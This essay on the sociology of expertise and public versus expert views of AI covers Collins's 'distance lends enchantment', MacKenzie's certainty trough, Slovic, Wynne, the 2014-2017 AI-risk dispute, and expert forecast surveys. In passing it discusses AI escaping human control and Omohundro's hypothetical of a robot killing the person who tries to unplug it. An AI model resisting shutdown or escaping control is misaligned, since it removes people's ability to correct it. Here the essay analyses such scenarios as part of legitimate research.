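In *Changing Order* (1985), the British sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades observing how physicists settle disputes, examined the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them. Other laboratories built detectors and mostly found nothing, which could mean that Weber was wrong or that the new detectors were bad. Physicists could not check a detector by whether it gave the correct result, because they disagreed about what the correct result was and needed a good detector to find out. Collins calls this circular problem the experimenter's regress. He told the magazine The New Atlantis that repeating an experiment depended on unwritten skills, which scientists passed on in person, much as people become fluent in a language.

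*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) explains that scientists who have lived through a scientific dispute know how much judgment went into its outcome, but that this awareness disappears as the result spreads. The paper illustrates this with a target. The core-set is in the centre and consists of the people working directly on the disputed question, often about a dozen scientists. Scientists in other specialties are around them, and the general public is on the outside.

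Members of the core-set keep hearing each other's counter-arguments, so they are slow to become certain. Everyone else learns about the work from conversations, journals and the news, which have to simplify it. People further out also have little use for small doubts, because they usually face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund a line of research. Once they have acted on that decision, any remaining doubts are harder to sustain. According to Collins and Evans, scientists in other specialties usually become the most certain in the short term. For AI, that would mean physicists or biologists more than people who rarely read about science.

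In *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (Physics Today, 2015), Collins said that the further people are from scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks. He calls this effect "distance lends enchantment". Distance can therefore make one person sure that machines will soon outthink us and another sure that AI is a fraud.

Brooks and others argue that people who don't build the machines cannot see the difficulties. This outsider claim is a simple form of Collins's idea that doubts disappear with distance. It leaves out the possibility that distance makes people too sure that a technology will fail. Collins's idea is also about certainty, not fear, so someone without doubts could as easily be delighted by a technology as afraid of it.

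Collins's evidence comes from long, close observation of a few specialised sciences. Collins and Evans present their target diagram as a sketch and do not measure how certain the people in each zone were.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a history of nuclear missile guidance, a technology that nobody could fully test. In inertial guidance, instruments on board measure the missile's acceleration, and a computer uses the measurements to work out its speed and position without any outside signal. A tiny error in the instruments can cause a large miss. The United States tested its long-range missiles mostly over the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, where the pull of gravity is slightly different. Wartime accuracy therefore had to be inferred from tests under different conditions.

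*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the place where people produce knowledge about it. Uncertainty starts fairly high among the makers, because they know what could be wrong with their results. It falls to its lowest point, the trough, among people who are committed to the technology and use the results without producing them. It rises again among people who are alienated from the institutions behind the technology or committed to a rival one, such as supporters of bombers in the case of missiles. MacKenzie proposes this curve to replace the intuitive view that the people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and those ignorant of it are fearful, which he calls an oversimplification.

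MacKenzie's curve shows the alienated group as the most uncertain. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe both the makers and the outsiders as acutely uncertain but do not rank them. They add that the outsiders' objections may be moral, economic or political rather than technical.

Because the curve falls and then rises, it does not predict in general whether outsiders are surer than insiders. Suppose that makers rate their confidence in a technology at 60 out of 100 on average, committed users at 80 and alienated people at 30 (the numbers are invented). If 80% of the public are users and 20% are alienated, the public averages 70 and looks more confident than the makers. If the two groups are equal in size, the public averages 55 and looks less confident. With 60% users, the public averages 60, the same as the makers. A survey that treats the public as one group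 could produce any of these results, and all three would be consistent with the trough, so testing the theory requires separating the public by use and by attitude to the institutions.

Weizenbaum and his secretary fit the curve well, but Simon and Newell, who made bold forecasts, do not. The missile engineers were unsure how accurate an existing weapon was, whereas Simon and Newell were predicting what future machines would do. People can know the faults of their current machine in detail and still be too optimistic about the next one.

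The trough is also a drawing with no measurements on its axes. Much of the evidence behind it came from interviews in the nuclear weapons complex, where secrecy laws limited what people could say. MacKenzie belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and in Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), in *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, he recalls that fellow scholar Langdon Winner criticised the book for not condemning the enterprise. MacKenzie felt he could not denounce people whose hospitality he had accepted. He also says that learning to see the world as the people he studies do changes him. So even a researcher may think differently about a technology after visiting it, for reasons other than technical knowledge.

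### Researchers who doubt and entrepreneurs who promise

Brown and Michael interviewed people closely involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissue into people, and found that the same person can be in two places on the curve. In the early 1990s, genetic modification seemed likely to stop the immune system from almost immediately destroying a transplanted pig organ. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everybody would get a pig's heart at fifty. But after scientists dealt with the first immune reaction, they encountered others, and there was also a danger that patients would catch diseases from the animals.

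The scientists were cautious about their laboratory findings but made strong public claims about what those findings would lead to. Brown and Michael explain this by distinguishing two roles. As a researcher, a scientist produces knowledge and sees its weaknesses. As an entrepreneur seeking investment, the same scientist uses that knowledge and sounds as certain as any other committed user. Brown and Michael see no necessary contradiction in this, but point out that entrepreneurs can gain from an early rise in the share price, while investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the losses if the promise fails.

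The curve also changes over time. Ten years after the excitement, everybody Brown and Michael interviewed was less hopeful, including people who had once believed the promises. According to a government regulator, kidney patients' associations had pushed hard for the technology but quickly lowered their expectations when they learned about the obstacles. Brown and Michael describe this as a narrowing of the trough, since fewer people remained certain.

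Not everyone applied the lesson of xenotransplantation to stem cells, which were then attracting similar hopes. A biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls", and blamed the pressure to exaggerate on the need to raise money. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation expected fewer obstacles because growing human cells, unlike putting a pig's kidney into a person, was not unnatural. Brown and Michael conclude that people close to basic research were more likely to generalise from past disappointments.

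The researchers call their evidence a small snapshot, and it relies on memory. The surgeon admitted to speaking with hindsight, and people who know that a project has stalled may remember having had more doubts than they did. People who lost hope in the 1990s were right about the 1996 trials, but the technology was not impossible. In January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore gave a man a gene-edited pig's heart, and he lived for two months with it.

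The two roles matter for the outsider claim because they make "what practitioners think" ambiguous. An AI researcher may tell colleagues that a method is fragile and tell investors that it will transform the economy. People who hear only the second statement and believe it overestimate AI because of what a practitioner told them.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

People can fear a technology whether they are sure of it or doubt it. The American psychologist Paul Slovic studied fear more directly in a 1987 article in Science, which reviewed research on how people judged the risks of various activities and technologies. In one study, four groups ranked the same 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest. Three were lay groups in Oregon: members of the League of Women Voters, college students, and members of the Active Club, a service club for business and professional people. The fourth was a group of professional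 risk assessors.

| Item | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Slovic reported that experts' judgments of risk closely followed estimates of annual deaths from each hazard. Lay people could estimate annual deaths fairly well, but their judgments of risk depended on other things. Members of the League of Women Voters and students estimated that nuclear power killed the fewest people of any item in an ordinary year, yet they still rated it the riskiest. Correcting their estimates for an ordinary year would therefore not have removed their fear, which had more to do with the possibility of a catastrophe.

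Slovic described two groups of hazard characteristics, each made up of traits that tend to occur together. The first, dread, includes a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, deadly consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on it. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood by science, or slow to cause noticeable harm. Dread was more strongly related to how risky lay people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

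Unfamiliarity helps explain why people react more strongly to some accidents than to others. A train crash may kill many people but change little, because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power around the world. Slovic argued that people treat a small accident in a poorly understood system as a warning of worse to come. He thought lay people sometimes lacked information, but that their idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts left out.

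An AI that escapes human control would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so Slovic's work implies that the public would fear it no matter when they expected it to arrive. How experts should rank it depends on how they measure risk. If they count the deaths that AI has already caused, they should rank it low. But even a 5% chance of human extinction amounts to an expected 400 million deaths in a population of 8 billion, so an expert who accepted that estimate and judged risk by expected deaths would have to rank AI near the top.

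The comparison with AI practitioners is also imperfect because Slovic's experts assessed risks for a living and did not build reactors. The figures show a difference between two ways of judging risk, and are weak evidence of how building a technology affects fear of it.

### The deficit model and the Cumbrian sheep farmers

The deficit model is the view that the public distrusts a technology because people know too little about it, and that education is the remedy. Many AI researchers hold a similar view, attributing public concern about AI to misunderstanding. The British sociologist Brian Wynne became one of the deficit model's best-known critics after interviewing sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. He reported the results in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* in 1992.

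In May 1986, thunderstorms brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and politicians called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It promised that the ban would last about three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms still faced restrictions when Wynne wrote.

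The scientists had based their forecast on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills have acid peat, where caesium stays available to roots, so it passed from the soil into the grass and back into the sheep. The scientists took about two years to find the mistake. Meanwhile, farmers who followed the scientists' advice to hold on to their lambs lost compensation.

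The farmers also knew things that the scientists ignored. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots and compared the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead with the experiment but later quietly abandoned it for that reason.

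The Sellafield nuclear complex stood close to the most contaminated area. In 1957 a reactor fire there had spread radioactive material over much of the same land, and the authorities had kept many of the details secret. Scientists said the new contamination came from Chernobyl, based on the ratio between two forms of caesium, which was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the secrecy of 1957, which the interviewers did not at first recognise as an answer. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

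Wynne concluded that the farmers were judging whether the institutions deserved trust, and that the institutions' past conduct was reasonable evidence. Better lessons on caesium ratios would not have helped much. Seeing the science at first hand lowered the farmers' trust further. One farmer watched an official find 13 or 14 sheep over the limit, test them again and reduce the number to three. This is close to what MacKenzie would expect, since the farmers now saw the same uncertainties as the people who made the measurements.

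Most of the farmers did not express their doubts publicly. They had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they thought arguing with experts would only expose them to ridicule. Wynne remarks that an attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows". Public calm about a technology can therefore hide distrust, and a sudden change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

Collins and Evans accept that the scientists should have listened to the farmers, but for a different reason. They argue that the farmers had specialist knowledge of sheep and hills, though no certificates, so they were not lay people and belonged in the core-set from an early stage. On this reading, one group of experts ignored another, and the case therefore does not establish that people without special knowledge judge a technology well. Wynne (2008) replied that Collins and Evans, among others, had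 misunderstood the criticism of the deficit model.

A copywriter may know better than an engineer whether a chatbot's work is good enough to replace hers, and she may have good reasons to distrust the company that sells it. But she can't tell from either when machines will match people at every task.

### What the accounts predict about AI

These are the predictions that follow if each account holds for AI. Where it offers no clear answer, the table leaves a dash.

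| Account | Who expects most from AI | Who is surest | Who fears AI most | Would more knowledge reduce fear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance lends enchantment | Some outsiders, while others expect least | Scientists in other fields | – | It would reduce certainty, with no clear effect on fear |
| Certainty trough | Committed users | Committed users | Probably people alienated from AI or its makers | Not steadily, since makers have doubts too |
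| Researcher and entrepreneur roles | Practitioners seeking investment, and early believers | The same people, in smaller numbers if hopes fail | Probably people whose work or values AI threatens | Knowledge of past failures would reduce hopes |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | – | – | The public, for uncontrollable or catastrophic AI | Only if AI came to seem familiar and controllable |
| Deficit model | – | – | People who know least | Yes |
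| Trust in institutions (Cumbria) | – | Official experts | People whom those institutions have misled or ignored | Only if they trust the source, and it could increase fear |

The entries for the trough under fear are the least secure. A person alienated from AI companies may doubt that their products work. Someone who thinks AI is useless has no reason to fear that it will take over the world, but may still fear that a hospital or an employer will rely on it.

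A survey showing that the public fears AI more than practitioners do would fit the deficit model, Slovic's findings and Wynne's explanation equally well. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know whether fear falls as people learn more, whether it depends on who teaches them, and whether they still fear the same things afterward. A survey showing that the public expects more from AI than practitioners do would fit both Collins and MacKenzie. Collins would attribute the difference to technical knowledge, while MacKenzie would attribute it to both knowledge and commitment to the technology.

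The full outsider claim needs something like Collins's idea to explain why outsiders expect powerful AI too soon, and something like the deficit model to explain why they would worry less if they knew more. Collins does not accept that second part as a general rule. He told Physics Today that teaching the public more science will not by itself bring them to agree about global warming, since scientists know far more and don't always agree either.

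## The argument that outsiders fear AI because they do not know how hard it is, 2014 to 2017

Collins and Evans expected scientists in neighbouring fields to become more certain about a piece of research than the general public does. A physicist, an astronomer and two technology entrepreneurs, whose warnings about AI made headlines from 2014, were in roughly that position. Several AI researchers replied that these people did not understand the technology.

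### The warnings

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, compared developing AI to summoning a demon (Fortune, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, 2014). The next month he wrote on the website Edge that something "seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or ten at most. The comment later disappeared from the site, but part of it survives in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

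That December, the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He reasoned that a machine able to match people would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete.

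Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them in January 2015 in a question session on Reddit. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, but he thought that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern (Salon, *Vaccines make the top of the list*, 2015). The astronomer Martin Rees had worried for longer. His 2003 book *Our Final Century* was about catastrophes that new technologies could cause, and in 2012 he helped found a centre at Cambridge University that studies existential risk.

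Of these warnings, only Musk's comment on Edge gave an early date. Two months later he wrote on Reddit that "the timeframe is not immediate", according to TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk warned that humanity should be concerned about this* (2015), though he may have meant a different event. Hawking gave the BBC no date. The same BBC article quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected full AI within the next few decades, about as soon as Gates did, but believed that people would stay in charge of it for a long time. Their expected dates therefore cannot explain why Gates was worried and Carpenter was hopeful.

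### The reply from people who build AI

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no way for their software to turn evil. He compared working on that danger to working on overpopulation on Mars. It might matter in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to do anything useful about it now. He said translation programs had processed nearly all the existing texts in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

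In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that, as far as he knew, Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and had not worked substantially with AI. He then turned to AI researchers, starting with Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni thought the popular dystopian picture was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy".

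The best-known version of this argument came from Rodney Brooks in July 2017. Musk had just called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation and asked for regulation before it was too late. Two days later, at a TechCrunch robotics event at MIT, Brooks said that people who gave such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", and that those who do "know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". Both remarks are in Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

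Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The people who raise the alarm about AI do not work on it.
2. People who do not work on AI do not know how hard it is to make a system that works reliably.
3. Without that knowledge, they overestimate what machines can do now and how soon machines will do more.
4. The alarm depends on those overestimates.
5. Therefore the alarm is unfounded.

The argument's conclusion goes further than its claim about outsiders, and it follows from the premises only if overestimates of AI are the best reason anyone has for alarm.

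"Product level" is also a demanding standard that has more to do with usefulness than with danger. A household robot that does its job once in 20 tries is useless. But a program with a 1-in-20 chance of breaking into a computer on each independent try would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. An engineer who knows how hard it is to build a good product therefore knows a lot about when customers will get one, but less about when a system could do harm.

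### From one task to many

Two months after the MIT event, Brooks (2017) published an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. One of them, confusing performance with competence, best explains why outsiders would overestimate machines. *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks, 2015) had already made this argument more briefly.

The argument starts from an inference we make about other people. When we see a person do one task, we infer that they can do a range of related ones, and we are usually right because a person's abilities tend to go together. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us clear directions in our own language, we think it worth asking them how to pay for the bus. Somebody who can tell us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee, and that a three-month-old baby can't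 play.

When people hear that a machine has given a photograph the label a person would give it, they assume the machine knows everything that person would know. In 2017 this was a mistake, because the programs that labelled photographs could do nothing else and had no information about what a person or a park was.

Brooks gave other, similar examples. A chess program could beat the world champion but could not explain why a move was good, beyond showing that it left the opponent with worse options. An image program could find a baby in a picture but might also have mistaken a grotesque collage of baby parts for a baby.

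Brooks thinks vocabulary makes the error worse. He borrows Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words that carry many meanings, such as "learn", "play" and "understand". A researcher uses "learn" for one narrow process, and the reader imagines a child who picks up a new game in an afternoon. Brooks partly blames researchers, but he blames their institutions' press offices more, because those offices are eager to claim progress. Drew McDermott had made a similar complaint about researchers' vocabulary in 1976. If Brooks and McDermott are right, some of the public's overestimate of AI comes from practitioners.

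Brooks's account is plausible, but he supports it with everyday examples rather than experiments. He does not measure how often people make the inference about machines, or whether those who make it are more afraid. The account also describes what machines could do at the time. Chatbots that accept images can now answer all the Frisbee questions, so that example no longer shows the difference between performance and competence.

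Brooks also argued against predicting AI's future by "exponentialism", the habit of assuming that any rapid improvement will continue at the same rate. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod then had 128, because customers did not need more once it could hold their whole music collection. He thought there was even less of a law governing progress in AI. Deep learning, the method behind the recent successes, had taken thirty years to develop, and nobody had been able to predict it.

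Brooks also argued that new technology spreads slowly. Factories were still running PCs with Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and one big maker of factory controllers aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. This is good evidence about robots and factories but much weaker evidence about AI that people use through a website, since he points out that deploying new code costs almost nothing.

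Brooks thought human-level AI was possible, and said he would never have entered the field otherwise. But he thought it was much further away than many commentators claimed, and from 2018 he published predictions with dates attached, which anyone could check.

### Autonomy and the missing people

In *AI Anxiety* (2017), the ethicist Deborah Johnson and her co-author Mario Verdicchio blame much of the fear on other misunderstandings: "sociotechnical blindness", confusion about autonomy, and a wrong picture of how technology develops.

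Sociotechnical blindness means looking at a program and forgetting the people and institutions around it. A trading program, for example, has an effect only inside a stock exchange, where people install it and treat its output as a purchase. Johnson and Verdicchio compare imagining a future AI that runs without people to imagining that trading programs could keep an exchange going when nobody wanted to make money and no companies existed behind the shares.

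The confusion about autonomy arises because the word has two meanings. In a person it means the capacity to choose and act freely. In a computer program it means only the capacity to settle a course of action while running, without human help. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) illustrates this with two versions of a program that buys shares in the best company. When two companies tie, one version asks its owner to choose. The other breaks the tie itself, perhaps by picking the older company or using a random number. The second version is more autonomous and may surprise its owner, but it has no wishes of its own. People outside the field hear "autonomous" and imagine that it does. Johnson and Verdicchio hold AI researchers partly responsible, since researchers chose the word.

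The wrong picture of AI development jumps straight to the end point. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss an example by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person who tries to unplug it. They ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. To stab anybody, the robot would need suitable arms, sensors and control software, and people would have had to decide to supply them.

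People decide how AI is built and used, which is a good reason to pay attention to those people but a weak reason to feel safe. People also decided to build the nuclear reactors that had accidents. Johnson and Verdicchio accept this. They write that people could release badly tested systems that escape control, and that this is already quite real for certain systems. They add that switching a system off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. They conclude that fear is justified but should be about the people who fund, design and approve AI. Understanding their argument would therefore change what someone fears, but would not necessarily reduce the fear.

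### The poll of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought by asking them. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, sent an anonymous survey question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, members it honours for long and significant contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

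| Answer | Share of replies | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. He regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that standard 92.5% of the replies supported his view.

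One of the 54 was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was very worried about AI. In a reply in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe point out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Etzioni had counted Russell as unworried because he chose "more than 25 years". Even Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* was Etzioni's main target, had written that the experts he surveyed gave too little weight to late arrival dates.

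Dafoe and Russell add that Bostrom and Müller had asked about danger in their survey. More than half of the highly cited AI researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity. But that figure combines moderately bad outcomes with catastrophes, and the sample was small. Dafoe and Russell's alternative headline, that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, is not much fairer than Etzioni's, because a Fellow can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable.

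The poll's answer options were also coarse. A Fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who expected it in a thousand years would both have ticked "more than 25 years" as the most likely answer. The poll is better evidence against Musk's date of five to ten years, if he meant superintelligence, since none of the 80 Fellows expected it within ten. It is no evidence against Gates, who would probably have ticked the same box as most of them. Etzioni also had no comparable answers from the public, so he could not say whether outsiders expected superintelligence sooner than the Fellows did.

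Etzioni replied that time would tell. He also apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

### Objections and answers

Russell's worry counts against the premise that people who raise the alarm do not work on AI. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Naam with his own list, which he limited to prominent professors and industry scientists who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or about runaway progress in the near future. Dafoe and Russell name Turing, Wiener, Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good as people who pointed to the risks, and say that none of them, to their knowledge, called superintelligence imminent. This is doubtful for Minsky, who in 1967 forecast success within a generation.

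The outsider claim includes the word "mainly", so a defender can answer that a list of worried researchers does not refute it, because the list cannot show how common they are. Showing that takes a paired survey, such as the one that the AI researcher Toby Walsh ran in early 2017. Brooks knew that some researchers were worried. He thought they had found an interesting problem and used their well-known voices to present it as urgent. That is a claim about their motives, not about whether they know how hard AI is.

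Another objection is that who holds a belief does not settle whether it is true. Hawking's argument about machines that redesign themselves would be no better or worse if Brooks had made it. But expertise still counts when listeners cannot judge an argument themselves, and most people cannot judge one about AI. Besides his credentials, Brooks gave reasons, which readers can assess directly.

People on both sides soon argued that their opponents did not understand AI. In his deleted comment, Musk wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like the AI laboratory DeepMind had "no idea" how fast the field was moving. In his view, the calm people were too far from the work. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, called people who spread fear of AI "pretty irresponsible", and Musk called Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject "limited" (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just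 Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*). The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos complained that many had "tried to educate" Musk without success, according to eTeknix's *Musk: Zuckerberg Doesn’t Get AI*. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg did AI research, so anyone who discounts Musk's fear for that reason should discount Zuckerberg's optimism too.

The argument's weakest premise is that alarm about AI depends on expecting it soon. Dafoe and Russell quote Bostrom's statement that his argument does not assume a big breakthrough is near. Two advocates of risk research wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted safety work to start early because they thought it would take several decades of research and coordination.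 If the machines are 40 years away and the safety work takes 30, the work must start within ten years to be finished in time.

Ng's comparison with Mars answers this, since he doubted that anyone could do useful work so far ahead. He added in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom, when they should prepare for lost jobs. Brooks instead expected people to meet somewhat troublesome machines long before dangerous ones, and to adjust both the machines and the world as they went along.

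The disagreement is therefore about whether early systems will show the important problems in a mild form, and whether people can study those problems before the systems exist. Dafoe and Russell thought people could already study them. In their view, the danger comes from giving a goal to a machine more intelligent than the people who specified it, when its behaviour is unpredictable and perhaps irreversible. Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960. The danger does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anybody, so neither Etzioni's point about autonomy nor Ng's about evil software addresses it.

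Experts can also overestimate the obstacles in their own field. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Dafoe and Russell write, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Brooks gave similar examples from AI. In 2015 he admitted that image labelling had become much better than practitioners would have predicted five years earlier, and that many researchers had wrongly been sure there was no future in backpropagation, the learning method that led to deep learning. In 2017 he quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and wrote that he should probably be wary of it himself.

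These cases don't show that outsiders judge better. Szilard was a physicist too, so one insider was correcting another. Simon and Newell, who were as close to their work as anyone, made the opposite mistake. Because insiders have erred in both directions, their record is a reason to trust their predicted dates less, but not to move those dates earlier or later.

Finally, practitioners have a stake in the public staying calm about AI. When Brooks first told the public not to worry, he was running a company that sold a factory robot, and Motherboard noted the irony that his product could put people out of work. Ng was working for Baidu. Self-selection alone could also make researchers calmer than the public. In *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg’s Artificial Intelligence Divide* (Burch, 2017), Sameer Singh, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, said that he and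 many colleagues were positive about AI, "otherwise we wouldn't be working in this area".

Those who worried about AI had stakes too. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, reported that Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on the dangers of technology. Musk had also backed OpenAI, a laboratory that meant to develop safe AI. Ng did more than defend his industry. In a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) summarised, he said that hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. A salesman might not volunteer that warning, although investors could also take it as a sign that the technology works. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that in October 2023, after leaving Baidu, Ng was still calling talk of extinction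 exaggerated, while Sam Altman, a former student of his who now ran OpenAI, was warning about it.

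## When experts and the public expected human-level machines, 2012 to 2019

In January 2017, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales asked researchers and the public the same questions. By then, people had been arguing for more than two years about whether outsiders expect powerful machines too soon. Earlier surveys covered only people the organisers considered experts, and the results depended heavily on whom they invited.

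### Surveys of experts

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people in late 2012 and the first half of 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The response rate was 65% among people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 29% among the highly cited AI authors and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. The conference participants therefore made up 72 of the 170 respondents. Their 50% date was also 2040, earlier than those of the other three groups, so the survey would probably have produced a later date with fewer of them.

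In 2006, the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting put a similar question to an audience that included many prominent AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

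In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Many people close to the work were already worried, though few of them expected human-level machines within 20 years.

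Experts who find the question foolish may not reply to it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who had not answered, but got only three more replies, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that the people who answer such surveys almost certainly already think AGI is worth worrying about. If so, the experts' published dates are too early, and the true gap between experts and the public could be wider than the surveys suggest. Surveys of the public that rely on volunteers have the same problem, though.

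Katja Grace's team tried to reduce self-selection bias in its 2016 survey by leaving the subject out of the invitation and paying people to respond. As *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports, the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) took part. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061. Researchers who were asked about every occupation, rather than every task, put the 50% date at 2138.

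Experts' forecasts have also changed over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists 19 surveys on human-level machines, the first from 1972. Most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but after 2016 they moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. By October 2023 they were moving earlier. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues report that the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level machines was 13 years earlier than the one given a year before.

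### Walsh's comparison

Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom's results leaned towards early dates because so many of their respondents worked on artificial general intelligence. He expected other AI researchers and roboticists to be more cautious. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports answers collected from three groups between 20 January and 5 February 2017. The groups were 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 roboticists, and 548 readers of an article on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The roboticists were either authors from a leading robotics conference or Fellows of the main professional society in the field.

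Everybody first looked at 70 occupations and marked the ones they thought machines were likely to take over within two decades. The final question asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This was Müller and Bostrom's definition, so the results of the two surveys can go side by side:

| Group | Year asked | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
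|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Their artificial general intelligence group | 2012 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Their highly cited AI authors | 2013 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh's AI authors | 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
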